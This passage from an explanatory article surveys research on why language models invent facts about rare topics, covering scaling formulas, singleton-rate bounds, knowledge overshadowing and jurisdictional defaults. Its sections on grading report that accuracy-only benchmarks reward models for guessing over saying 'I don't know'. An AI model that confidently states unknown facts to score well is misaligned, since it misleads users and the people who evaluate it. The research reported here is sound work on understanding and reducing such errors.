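The formula is based on superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The network represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. If there were no more concepts than dimensions, the directions could all be at right angles, and reading one would pick up nothing from the others. Language models learn far more concepts than that, so the directions overlap.

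Smith and colleagues write the result of reading concept i as:

rᵢ = vᵢ·vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vᵢ·vⱼ

The first term is the signal from the concept itself, and the second is interference from all the other concepts. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so going from 2,500 dimensions to 10,000 would halve the overlap from 0.02 to 0.01. The model recalls a concept if its signal is stronger than the interference. More training text on a concept strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference.

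To derive the formula from this, Smith and colleagues assume that concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the k-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to k⁻ᵃ. They estimate a at about 1.23. If signal strength is frequency raised to some power b, the model recalls every concept for which k⁻ᵃᵇ is greater than 1/√N. The number of concepts it can recall is therefore proportional to N raised to the power 1/(2ab). They also assume that N grows as a power of P. By a similar argument, the recalled share is a power of S. Taking logarithms turns this product of powers into the sum in the brackets. They chose the logistic function because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, not because it follows from the theory.

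According to Badhe and colleagues, interference harms rare concepts most, because common ones take up the main directions and rare ones share the rest. Gu, Lyu and colleagues explain it differently, comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it reduces prediction error most. In their account, a rare fact gets no space until the model is large enough to hold it in addition to the material that reduces error more.

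The knapsack account predicts sudden thresholds, like the jump from 30 to 40% in the biography experiment, but Smith and colleagues found a gradual curve. The two results are compatible, because an average over many facts with different thresholds would also look gradual. Smith and colleagues did not look inside any model, so their data can't show which explanation is correct.

### How much larger a model must be

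For a model with 70 billion parameters writing references on a topic with 100,000 works, the sum in the brackets is 1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 5 − 5.19 = −0.16, which gives a quality of 0.46. On a topic with 1,000 works, a hundredth as many, the sum drops by 0.46 × 2 = 0.92 and quality falls to 0.25.

To make up for that drop with size alone, log₁₀ P has to rise by 0.92/1.48 = 0.62. The model would need to be about 4.2 times larger (10^0.62), with roughly 290 billion parameters. The factor depends on how answers are scored. Smith and colleagues ran a second regression with answers scored only on whether the title was real, and its slopes (2.08 and 0.52) give a factor of 3.2.

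This trade-off is useful only in the middle of the curve. Moderate changes in size or frequency make little difference near the bottom, where the smallest models invent references on nearly every topic, or near the top, where there is little left to improve.

Extrapolating far beyond the tested models is even less reliable. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues had extrapolated from BLOOM that matching human accuracy on rare questions would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over ten thousand times either estimate.

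### Topic size is a loose measure of frequency

Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training data, and the number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure of how often each fact appears in text. A topic with a hundred times as many works also has many more works to remember, and each may appear in the training data hardly more often than a work on the smaller topic.

The task is also easier on large topics, because the models chose which ten references to give and could keep to famous ones. On health they could pick from millions of works, while on rural school dropout they had to recall ten of the 32 that OpenAlex lists, or others close to the subject. Part of the effect of S may therefore come from the number of correct answers available. A tenant's question about a notice period has only one correct answer, so the formula probably makes recalling a single obscure fact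 look easier than it is.

The biography experiments support this suspicion, because they measured the frequency of individual facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that the lowest frequency at which a model learned a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. A fact a hundred times rarer would need a model 100^(1/1.152), or about 54, times larger. Their models were small and the people in the biographies were invented, but for a single rare rule this is probably a better guide than 4.2.

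Frequency still seems to matter within a topic. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those the 405B version recalled correctly. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for 100 computer science references and looked up each paper's citation count. Among references to papers that exist, accuracy correlated with the logarithm of the citation count at 0.75.

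Cit
ation counts are also an imperfect measure of how often a researcher's name appears in training data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 140 models on 345 computer scientists. Citation counts and the citation-based h-index together explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised a researcher. Models recognised researchers whose names were attached to widely used software much more often than their citations would predict, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

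Li also found that a subject's prominence helps models recall some facts more than others. For prominent institutions and places, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may include a famous bridge's name without giving its opening date, just as they may describe an island without including its notice periods.

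### Newer models and stored facts

Better training methods have not clearly reduced the number of parameters a model needs to recall obscure facts. Across 93 open models, Li found that a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy on such facts. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size.

The relation with size partly results from how Li chose the test questions. Li dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. The lack of progress over time is more convincing, because Li also found it in published SimpleQA scores, though only for ten models.

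All of these studies measure whether models can recall facts, not whether they have stored them. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had encoded rare Wikipedia facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less reliably, and concluded that recall is now the main problem with rare facts. In Li's tests, however, reasoning before answering helped most on moderately obscure questions and not at all on the most obscure ones. Even the best models got only 22 to 28% of the most obscure questions right. If the models had stored those facts and only had trouble recalling them, reasoning should have recovered at least some.

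### Templates and near misses

At the bottom of the curve, models produce references by filling in a template. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, and SourceVerify could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in its references on all 24 topics.

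Larger models more often name a real work but get some of the details wrong. Niimi's test shows that these errors also vary with frequency within a single model. GPT-4.1 got 15 of the 100 references completely right, made mistakes in 68 others that matched a real paper, and invented 17. Among the 68, references to papers with more citations had more correct fields. Titles and first authors became more accurate at lower citation counts than other fields did, while co-authors and journal names were rarely right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. For the well-known paper "Switch Transformers", the model gave the correct title but listed the third author first, replaced the other two authors with four people who had not written it, and named the wrong publication.

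Full author lists seem to be especially hard for models to recall. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references from each model it tested and found that authors were the least accurate field for every model.

Publication years in Niimi's test were no more accurate for papers with more citations. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a plausible year from the topic instead of recalling the real one. The prompt may also have contributed, since it specified recent papers and used 2023 as its example year. All four faulty references that Niimi examines in detail are dated 2023.

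Li's results on founding years do not have this problem, and they also suggest that models guess. Models gave wrong answers to as many as 37 to 47% of those questions, compared with under 1% of questions about capital cities. Almost any four-digit year looks plausible as a founding year, just as almost any number of days looks plausible as a notice period.

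## Why a model guesses instead of leaving a blank

A model that has not learned a founding year or a notice period usually makes up a plausible one. This is partly because pretraining rewards the model for imitating its source text, which keeps introducing facts that appear nowhere else. To imitate that text well, the model must also make factual claims that are not in its training data, and most such claims are false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this idea to derive a minimum error rate that developers can estimate from their own training data.

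The minimum applies to a model straight after pretraining. Post-training could remove much of the guessing, and the way developers grade their models may help explain why it has not removed more.

### Estimating what a sample missed

Suppose a biologist records 100 butterflies in a forest and wants to know the probability that the next one belongs to a species not yet on the list. This probability is called the missing mass. Alan Turing devised a simple estimate of it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The biologist divides the number of species recorded exactly once by the number of butterflies recorded. If 12 species appear once, the estimate is 12%.

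We can see why this works by removing one butterfly at random from the sample of 100. The other 99 will lack its species only if it was the sole example, which is true of 12 of the butterflies. If each butterfly in turn had been the last one caught, it would have been a new species 12% of the time.

The same estimate works for a corpus. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements, including repeats. If 2,000 of the 10,000 statements in a corpus state facts that appear only once, the rate is 0.20. About 20% of further statements from the same source would state facts missing from the corpus.

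Collecting more text may not lower the rate much. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share often appears exactly once, no matter how large the sample is. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into one that appears only once.

### Kalai and Vempala's bound

The bound covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post about what someone had for lunch, with the place, the day and the reason. For at least 99% of possible training sets:

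hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

- The hallucination rate is the probability that the model produces a false statement when it generates text without a prompt.
- Miscalibration, between 0 and 1, measures how far the model's probabilities for statements are from the frequencies of those statements in the source.
- The third term compares the number of true statements with the number of plausible false ones.
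- n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact.

With 10,000 documents and 2,000 statements that appear only once, the singleton rate is 0.20 and 7/√n is 0.07, which leaves 0.13 before subtracting the other two terms. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, those terms total only 0.0003, so at least about 13% of the model's statements would be false. With a million documents and the same singleton rate, the minimum would be about 19%.

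The third term can also make the bound useless. For each person, one birthday is correct and 364 are wrong. If the only possible errors are wrong dates for real people, this term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is more than the singleton rate is ever likely to be.

Calibration usually refers to how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, but Kalai and Vempala use it to compare how often the model produces statements with how often they appear in the source. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million each also have an average frequency of one in a million in the source.

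### From calibration to false statements

In the worked example, about 20% of the source's statements are about facts missing from the corpus. A calibrated model has to assign roughly the same share of its probability to statements that aren't in the corpus. If it assigned less, it would repeat statements from the corpus more often than the source does. But nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

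Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true, so their result does not depend on errors in the training data. They also assume that the documents are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They can relax the last assumption somewhat, but it fails for facts with a pattern. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can predict tomorrow's lunch without having read about it.

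No general proof could give a much higher minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that memorises the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the singleton rate. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

The bound also doesn't explain some well-known errors, such as invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most papers and books appear many times online, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store many kinds of information besides paper titles.

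### Judging validity and saying "I don't know"

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument more general by showing that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. *Nature* published the paper online in April 2026 and in print that May, following the 2025 preprint with the birthday example.

Their recognition task is a set of texts, half of them valid texts drawn from the source and half random errors. They turn the language model into a judge by counting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For any model:

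error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. δ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the source gives them. If the last two terms are small and the model misjudges 10% of the texts, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/E, while the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, so it is at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test. The other mistake is to reject a valid text, such as a true birthday that was missing from the corpus. Valid texts are half of the test, so the rejected ones make up twice as large a share of the source as of the test. A calibrated model gives texts below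 the threshold about the same total probability as the source does, and nearly all of those texts are errors.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. The less probability a model gives to the text that comes next, the more pretraining penalises it. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold as a group, scaling all their probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, so training that can make this adjustment normally does.

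Unlike the 2024 bound, this one includes prompts and counts "I don't know" as a valid answer. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the source very poorly. Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose people in the source answer 70% of questions about birthdays and say "I don't know" to the rest. A model that abstained every time it lacked the date would abstain more often than they do, and δ would increase. Pretraining pushes the model towards abstaining 30% of the time, even though the people know dates that it doesn't.

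For arbitrary facts with a fixed format, Kalai and colleagues derive another version of the singleton bound:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and a singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data. For birthdays, 2/E is only 0.005. The next term is 0.90 with 10,000 examples, which makes the bound useless for small corpora, but the term falls to 0.005 with a billion examples. If 20% of those billion examples were singletons, a calibrated model would get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

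### Tests on small models

Nobody outside the companies can count singletons in a commercial corpus, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models whose training data they controlled. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often records repeated.

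The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50%. It can stay below the singleton rate because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model type and the data, so they treat the bound as a guide to the direction in which error rates change rather than a formula for predicting them.

They then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting about 6% of the records an extra time. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate. The models produced the repeated records more often and unfamiliar combinations less often. Miscalibration doesn't automatically help, though. Under the bound, a miscalibrated model can make fewer errors, but a model could also be miscalibrated because it produces too many falsehoods.

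### Statements outside the training data

A developer cannot avoid false statements just by giving up calibration, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements not in its training data. Since the training data are all true in this framework, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that the reverse nearly holds too, whether or not the model is calibrated.

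Let K be the largest possible number of facts and U the number of unseen statements. For a chosen failure probability δ (not the δ above), the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and δ = 0.05, the factor in brackets is 0.98. A model that puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements therefore puts at least 9.8% on false ones. It doesn't help to spread this probability thinly, because almost all unseen statements are false, or to concentrate it on one statement, because the model has no information for choosing a true one.

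Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows, and in this example it would guarantee nothing once the corpus exceeded about 1,000 documents. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the corpus, so more data helps only if it leads the model to make fewer statements of its own.

Their experiments are less informative than the proofs. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges assessed whether a text was recognisable as a review, not whether its claims were true.

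The theorem also does not cover new statements that a model can work out. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can get a sum right even if nobody has written it down before. A notice period is closer to the arbitrary facts in the proofs, although a model might infer something about it from the laws of similar places.

### Text the sampling could not reach

These results measure only part of a coverage gap. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new, so it covers only facts that the sampling could have reached but missed. In this framework, a fact is anything the source can contain. In Das and Srivastava's example of a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement in Wikipedia is a fact and everything else is a hallucination.

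A paywalled paper that the crawler can never fetch adds nothing to the singleton rate or the missing mass. This is an inference from the definitions, not one of the published theorems. If a corpus holds a million statements from free medical abstracts and 50,000 of them appear once, the singleton rate is 5%. If journals then publish another million findings behind a paywall, the rate is still 5%, even though the model has no direct source for any of them. By the same definitions, a correct guess about one of these findings would count as a hallucination.

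The same is true of paper archives and of regulations in a language that the filter always discards. The tenant's statute counts towards the bound if a crawler could have collected it from one government page, but not if it exists only in print. A low singleton rate is therefore no evidence that a model can answer questions about material outside the source of its training data.

Actual error rates on such questions may be much higher than the minimum. The version of the theorem that covers prompts assumes that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in training, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the mix differs. People who ask a model about an obscure statute or a restricted paper are probably asking about something that was rare in its training data.

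The bound is also an average. Kalai and Vempala extend it to separate types of fact, each with its own singleton rate, so a developer could in principle calculate one minimum for capital cities and another for tenancy rules. Even these separate minimums would not identify which answers are wrong.

### Grading that rewards any guess

Post-training can worsen a model's calibration. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published charts showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Developers could use post-training to make a model abstain whenever it lacks a fact, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

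Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. If a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, scores 1/365 of a point on average.

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert questions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations and a 3 or 4 for an answer that does not help the user, which could include an honest "I don't know".

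They also tested how a method that reduces errors scores under this grading. A model answered each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table compares the models with and without this check. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the penalised score subtracts one point for each error.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalised score | Penalised score with check |
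|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalised score, so a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would reject it. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models it caused. To measure that, researchers would have to train similar models under different grading rules and compare them. Developers also choose which scores to pursue, so changing public benchmarks might not be enough.

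### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. To make answering worthwhile only when a model's chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. If t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right about the tenant's notice period has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. With an 80% chance, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Awarding 0.75 points for abstaining and deducting nothing for errors creates the same incentive.

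Exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that graders should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong answer in a quiz. If the question does not give the threshold, a model that rarely guesses will lose points on some tests, and one that often guesses will lose them on others. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore poor results on a separate hallucination test if the best-known leaderboards still reward guesses.

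With an open rubric, the consistency check improved the average score of all four models at every penalty tested. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so the result for that case comes from a modified check that chooses the better of the two answers.

Stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Real users rarely state a threshold, so a model that behaves well with an open rubric may still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

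### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning, a common part of post-training, is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. It may encourage guessing if the examples contain facts the model has not learned. The OpenAI preprint cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

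One plausible explanation is that the model quickly learns what a good answer looks like, which helps it use facts it already has. With more training, it also learns to reproduce answers that it had no basis for. If an example pairs an unfamiliar question with a confident answer, the model may learn that particular fact and also learn to answer other unfamiliar questions confidently.

Other research supports this. Miao and Kearns cite a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues as evidence that unfamiliar data in fine-tuning increases hallucination. They also cite a 2025 study by Zucchet and colleagues in which errors spiked as models learned new facts.

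Miao and Kearns also ran fine-tuning experiments on biographies of invented people, so the models' earlier training could not have included the facts. They used two sizes of T5, a Google model, and two of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and hallucinated less. New facts therefore seem to cause fewer hallucinations when the training data repeat them.

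At a singleton rate of about 28%, they then repeated only 5% of the biographies, ten times each, in the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed level, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

The same late repetition made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced their hallucinations, but only by 8 to 10%. Most current assistants generate text the same way as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is probably a poor guide to them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong. For a developer teaching a model a small island's statutes, the safest reading is that a single pass through the text could make the model guess more as well as learn some of the law.

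### Abstention as a way out

Kalai and Vempala say their bound does not make hallucination inevitable, and OpenAI says models "can abstain when uncertain". Some writers have still taken results like these as proof that models will always make things up. In 2024, *Scientific American* ran an article titled "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating".

The OpenAI preprint gives a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what they cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem still applies, but the program's outputs would be so unlike the source text that δ would be large and the minimum error rate would fall to zero. This kind of miscalibration is harmless to a user, because a model can abstain far more often than people do in the source text and still give accurate estimates of how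 likely its answers are to be right.

Models can learn to leave a blank to some extent. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models were asked to classify invented bacterial species and could answer "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models.

A model that abstains loses some answers it would have guessed correctly. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction that errors carried no penalty. Without the instruction, the model abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. With it, the model abstained on only 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. Per 100 questions, abstaining more often lost about 6 correct answers and avoided about 56 errors. Abstaining is therefore better unless the benefit of a correct answer is more than about ten times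 the harm of an error.

Refusing to answer may be a worse trade on other material. If a model is right 70% of the time on a group of questions, refusing to answer them loses 70 correct answers for every 30 errors it prevents. A doctor or a tenant might still prefer the refusals, but someone looking for leads to check might not.

To abstain, a model must also detect that it lacks the fact, and a penalty for errors can't supply that information. Suppose the island's statute is missing from the corpus, which has thousands of pages about places where landlords must give 30 days' notice. The model might assign a 95% probability to 30 days being right. It would then answer even if an error lost 9 points, because that penalty discourages only answers with less than a 90% chance of being right.

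## What fills the gap: better-documented facts and other countries' rules

When a language model gives a tenant on a small island the wrong notice period, it has usually based its guess on related material it learned better, probably the law of larger places. It may answer for the wrong country if the tenant doesn't mention the island. Even if the tenant does, the model may not have learned the island's rule and may give another country's instead.

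### Knowledge overshadowing

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a well-documented fact can displace a less documented one that shares most of its wording. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, Alibaba's Qwen chat model named Yoshua Bengio, who works in Canada.

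Their definition uses two groups of training statements that share a run of words, *X*. In the more common group, *X* appears with a detail *a* and leads to the answer *Y_a*, while in the rarer group it appears with a detail *b* and leads to *Y_b*. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains *X* and *b* but the model answers *Y_a*. In the tenant's case, *X* is the question about a landlord's notice, *a* is a large country and *b* is the island, so the model gives the answer for the large country even though the island's name is in the prompt.

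Zhang and colleagues measure this with a relative hallucination rate:

R = p(Yₐ | X with b) / p(Yₐ | X with a)

If a model gives the large country's notice period in 90% of its answers about that country and in 45% of its answers about the island, R is 0.5. An R of 1 means the distinguishing detail makes no difference.

### The log-linear law

Nobody can count every phrasing of a fact in a web corpus, so Zhang and colleagues made artificial statements out of random tokens and trained models on them from scratch. They varied one of three quantities at a time:

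- P is relative popularity, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
- L is relative length, the number of tokens in X and b together divided by the number in b. They count seven tokens in "A famous singer in North Korea is", of which "singer" is one, so L = 7.
- S is the number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion.

The relative hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

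R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are fitted constants. Under this law, raising the ratio of common to rare statements from 10 to 100 adds as much to R as raising it from 1 to 10. The line has to flatten eventually, because R can't rise much above 1 in a model that has learned the common statements well.

The pattern also appears in ordinary language. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on invented events and asked where each had happened. For Llama 2 7B, R was 51.2% when one answer was 10 times as common as the other and 74.4% when it was 100 times as common. In the 2025 paper, they used the law fitted on random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on this kind of task. The predictions were off by an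 average of 8.0% of the actual rate, or about 4 points when the actual rate was 50%. However, these facts were invented too, and a real corpus is much messier.

The claim about model size is the least secure. It seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall obscure references better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so merge rare statements into common patterns. But in the random-token tests of their 2024 paper, R averaged 77.3% for the smallest model in the Pythia family and 82.1% for one about 17 times larger, and at the highest imbalance the larger model had the lower R. The datasets were also tiny, so even a small model had room to store the rare statements, as it would not with a web corpus.

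Overshadowing may also change during training. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) tracks its onset, duration and recovery over repeated passes through the data, which suggests that it sometimes goes away with more training.

To get evidence from a real corpus, Zhang and colleagues questioned the open model OLMo and searched its training text. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, the corpus had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. That count must have missed some, since the model also correctly named Fei-Fei Li. They publish only five such examples, which is too few to test the law.

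In the controlled experiments, the training data always included the rare fact. Overshadowing can therefore cause errors about facts that are in the training data, and Zhang and colleagues argue that more common facts can overshadow even those that are not rare. If a statute is missing from the training data, a model should give the common answer at least as often, although the researchers did not test this.

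### Confidence in familiar answers

A model can be just as confident in a familiar wrong answer as in a correct one. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept multiple-choice questions and their correct answers fixed and varied how well known the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.1% right when the wrong options were chosen at random and 58.7% when they were all better known than the correct one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. Some smaller models did slightly better when the wrong options were famous, perhaps because a famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out.

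Across 22 open models, the average probability of the chosen option stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 whether that option was obscure or famous. Accuracy fell from 45% for the most obscure choices to 3% for the most famous. Much of that fall comes from the test's design, because the correct answers were mostly obscure and several versions made all or most of the wrong options more famous. The steady confidence is more informative, because it shows that the models' probabilities did not drop for very famous choices, even though those were almost always wrong.

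When "None of the above" was the correct answer, the models chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most famous name 34% of the time.

### Amplifying the neglected detail

Zhang and colleagues also propose a fix called CoDA, which changes how the software picks each token and leaves the model's weights alone. It hides one word of the question at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without that word. If hiding "African" barely changes them, the model was ignoring it. CoDA then scores each candidate token y as follows:

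score(y) = log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden)

Suppose "Bengio" has a probability of 0.30 with "African" in the question and 0.40 without it, while an African researcher who is less famous has 0.02 and 0.005. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.75 for Bengio and 4 for the other researcher, so CoDA picks the other researcher. To avoid nonsense, it considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

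The tests of CoDA used two models with 7 billion parameters and counted only exact matches as correct. One task asked for a familiar proverb with an unexpected last word, and CoDA raised Llama 2's score from 28.8% to 41.9%. On questions where a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training, Llama 2's score rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. On the random-token statements, Mistral's score rose from 21.6% to 49.5%. These are the best results on each dataset, and the smallest gain on any task was 5.5 points.

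Asking the model several times and keeping the most consistent answer was less reliable. It lowered Llama 2's score on the random-token statements from 20.8% to 16.4%, possibly because the model kept repeating the common error.

CoDA helped less as the imbalance grew, because less of the rare fact was left to recover. If the model never learned the island's statute, CoDA has nothing to amplify, and suppressing "30 days" would only lead to another guess.

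### Which country a chatbot assumes

People often ask questions without naming a country. The country whose rules a model applies in that case is its jurisdictional default. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-written tax guidance that applied US rules.

To measure these defaults, Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", without naming a country. They gave each prompt in English and Chinese to four models developed in the United States and three developed in China. They tested each model without a system prompt (the instruction that a developer places before a conversation), with one that asked for a helpful and concise answer, and with one that told the model to give only its "single best response". An annotator sorted the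 2,520 answers by hand according to the country whose rules each one used.

The table pools all seven models. The first two rows combine the figures that Wang and Suresh report separately for American and Chinese models.

| System prompt | English questions answered with US rules | Chinese questions answered with China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Helpful and concise | 25.2% | 45.2% |
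| One answer only | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Instructing the models to give one answer tripled the share of English-language questions answered with US rules but hardly changed the share of Chinese-language questions answered with China's rules. With no system prompt, about 72% of the answers in English compared several countries or stayed general. The 74.5% therefore reflects which country the models choose when they must give one answer, and ordinary users asking in English would get US rules much less often. People asking in Chinese got China's rules about half the time even without that instruction.

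The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When told to give one answer, the Chinese models used US rules for 81.1% of English questions, compared with 69.6% for the American models. All seven models used US rules more often when asked in English and China's rules more often when asked in Chinese.

One bilingual annotator labelled the full set without knowing which model had written each answer. A second annotator relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree perfectly, was 0.78. Roughly one label in six is open to dispute, so the decimals in the table mean little. The difference between languages is far too large to come from labelling errors. When told to give one answer, the American models used US rules for 69.6% of English questions and for none of the Chinese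 ones.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed, as Wang and Suresh acknowledge. They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, but the English prompts use the American spelling "labor". The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one contains the mainland's legal term for administrative reconsideration. A model could reasonably treat these as clues to the country. The study also did not check whether the answers were correct for the country the model assumed.

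### US answers in other languages

Models can also give US rules when asked in languages that few Americans use. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied answers for 49 combinations of language and country. The researchers then asked 32 models the questions without naming a place.

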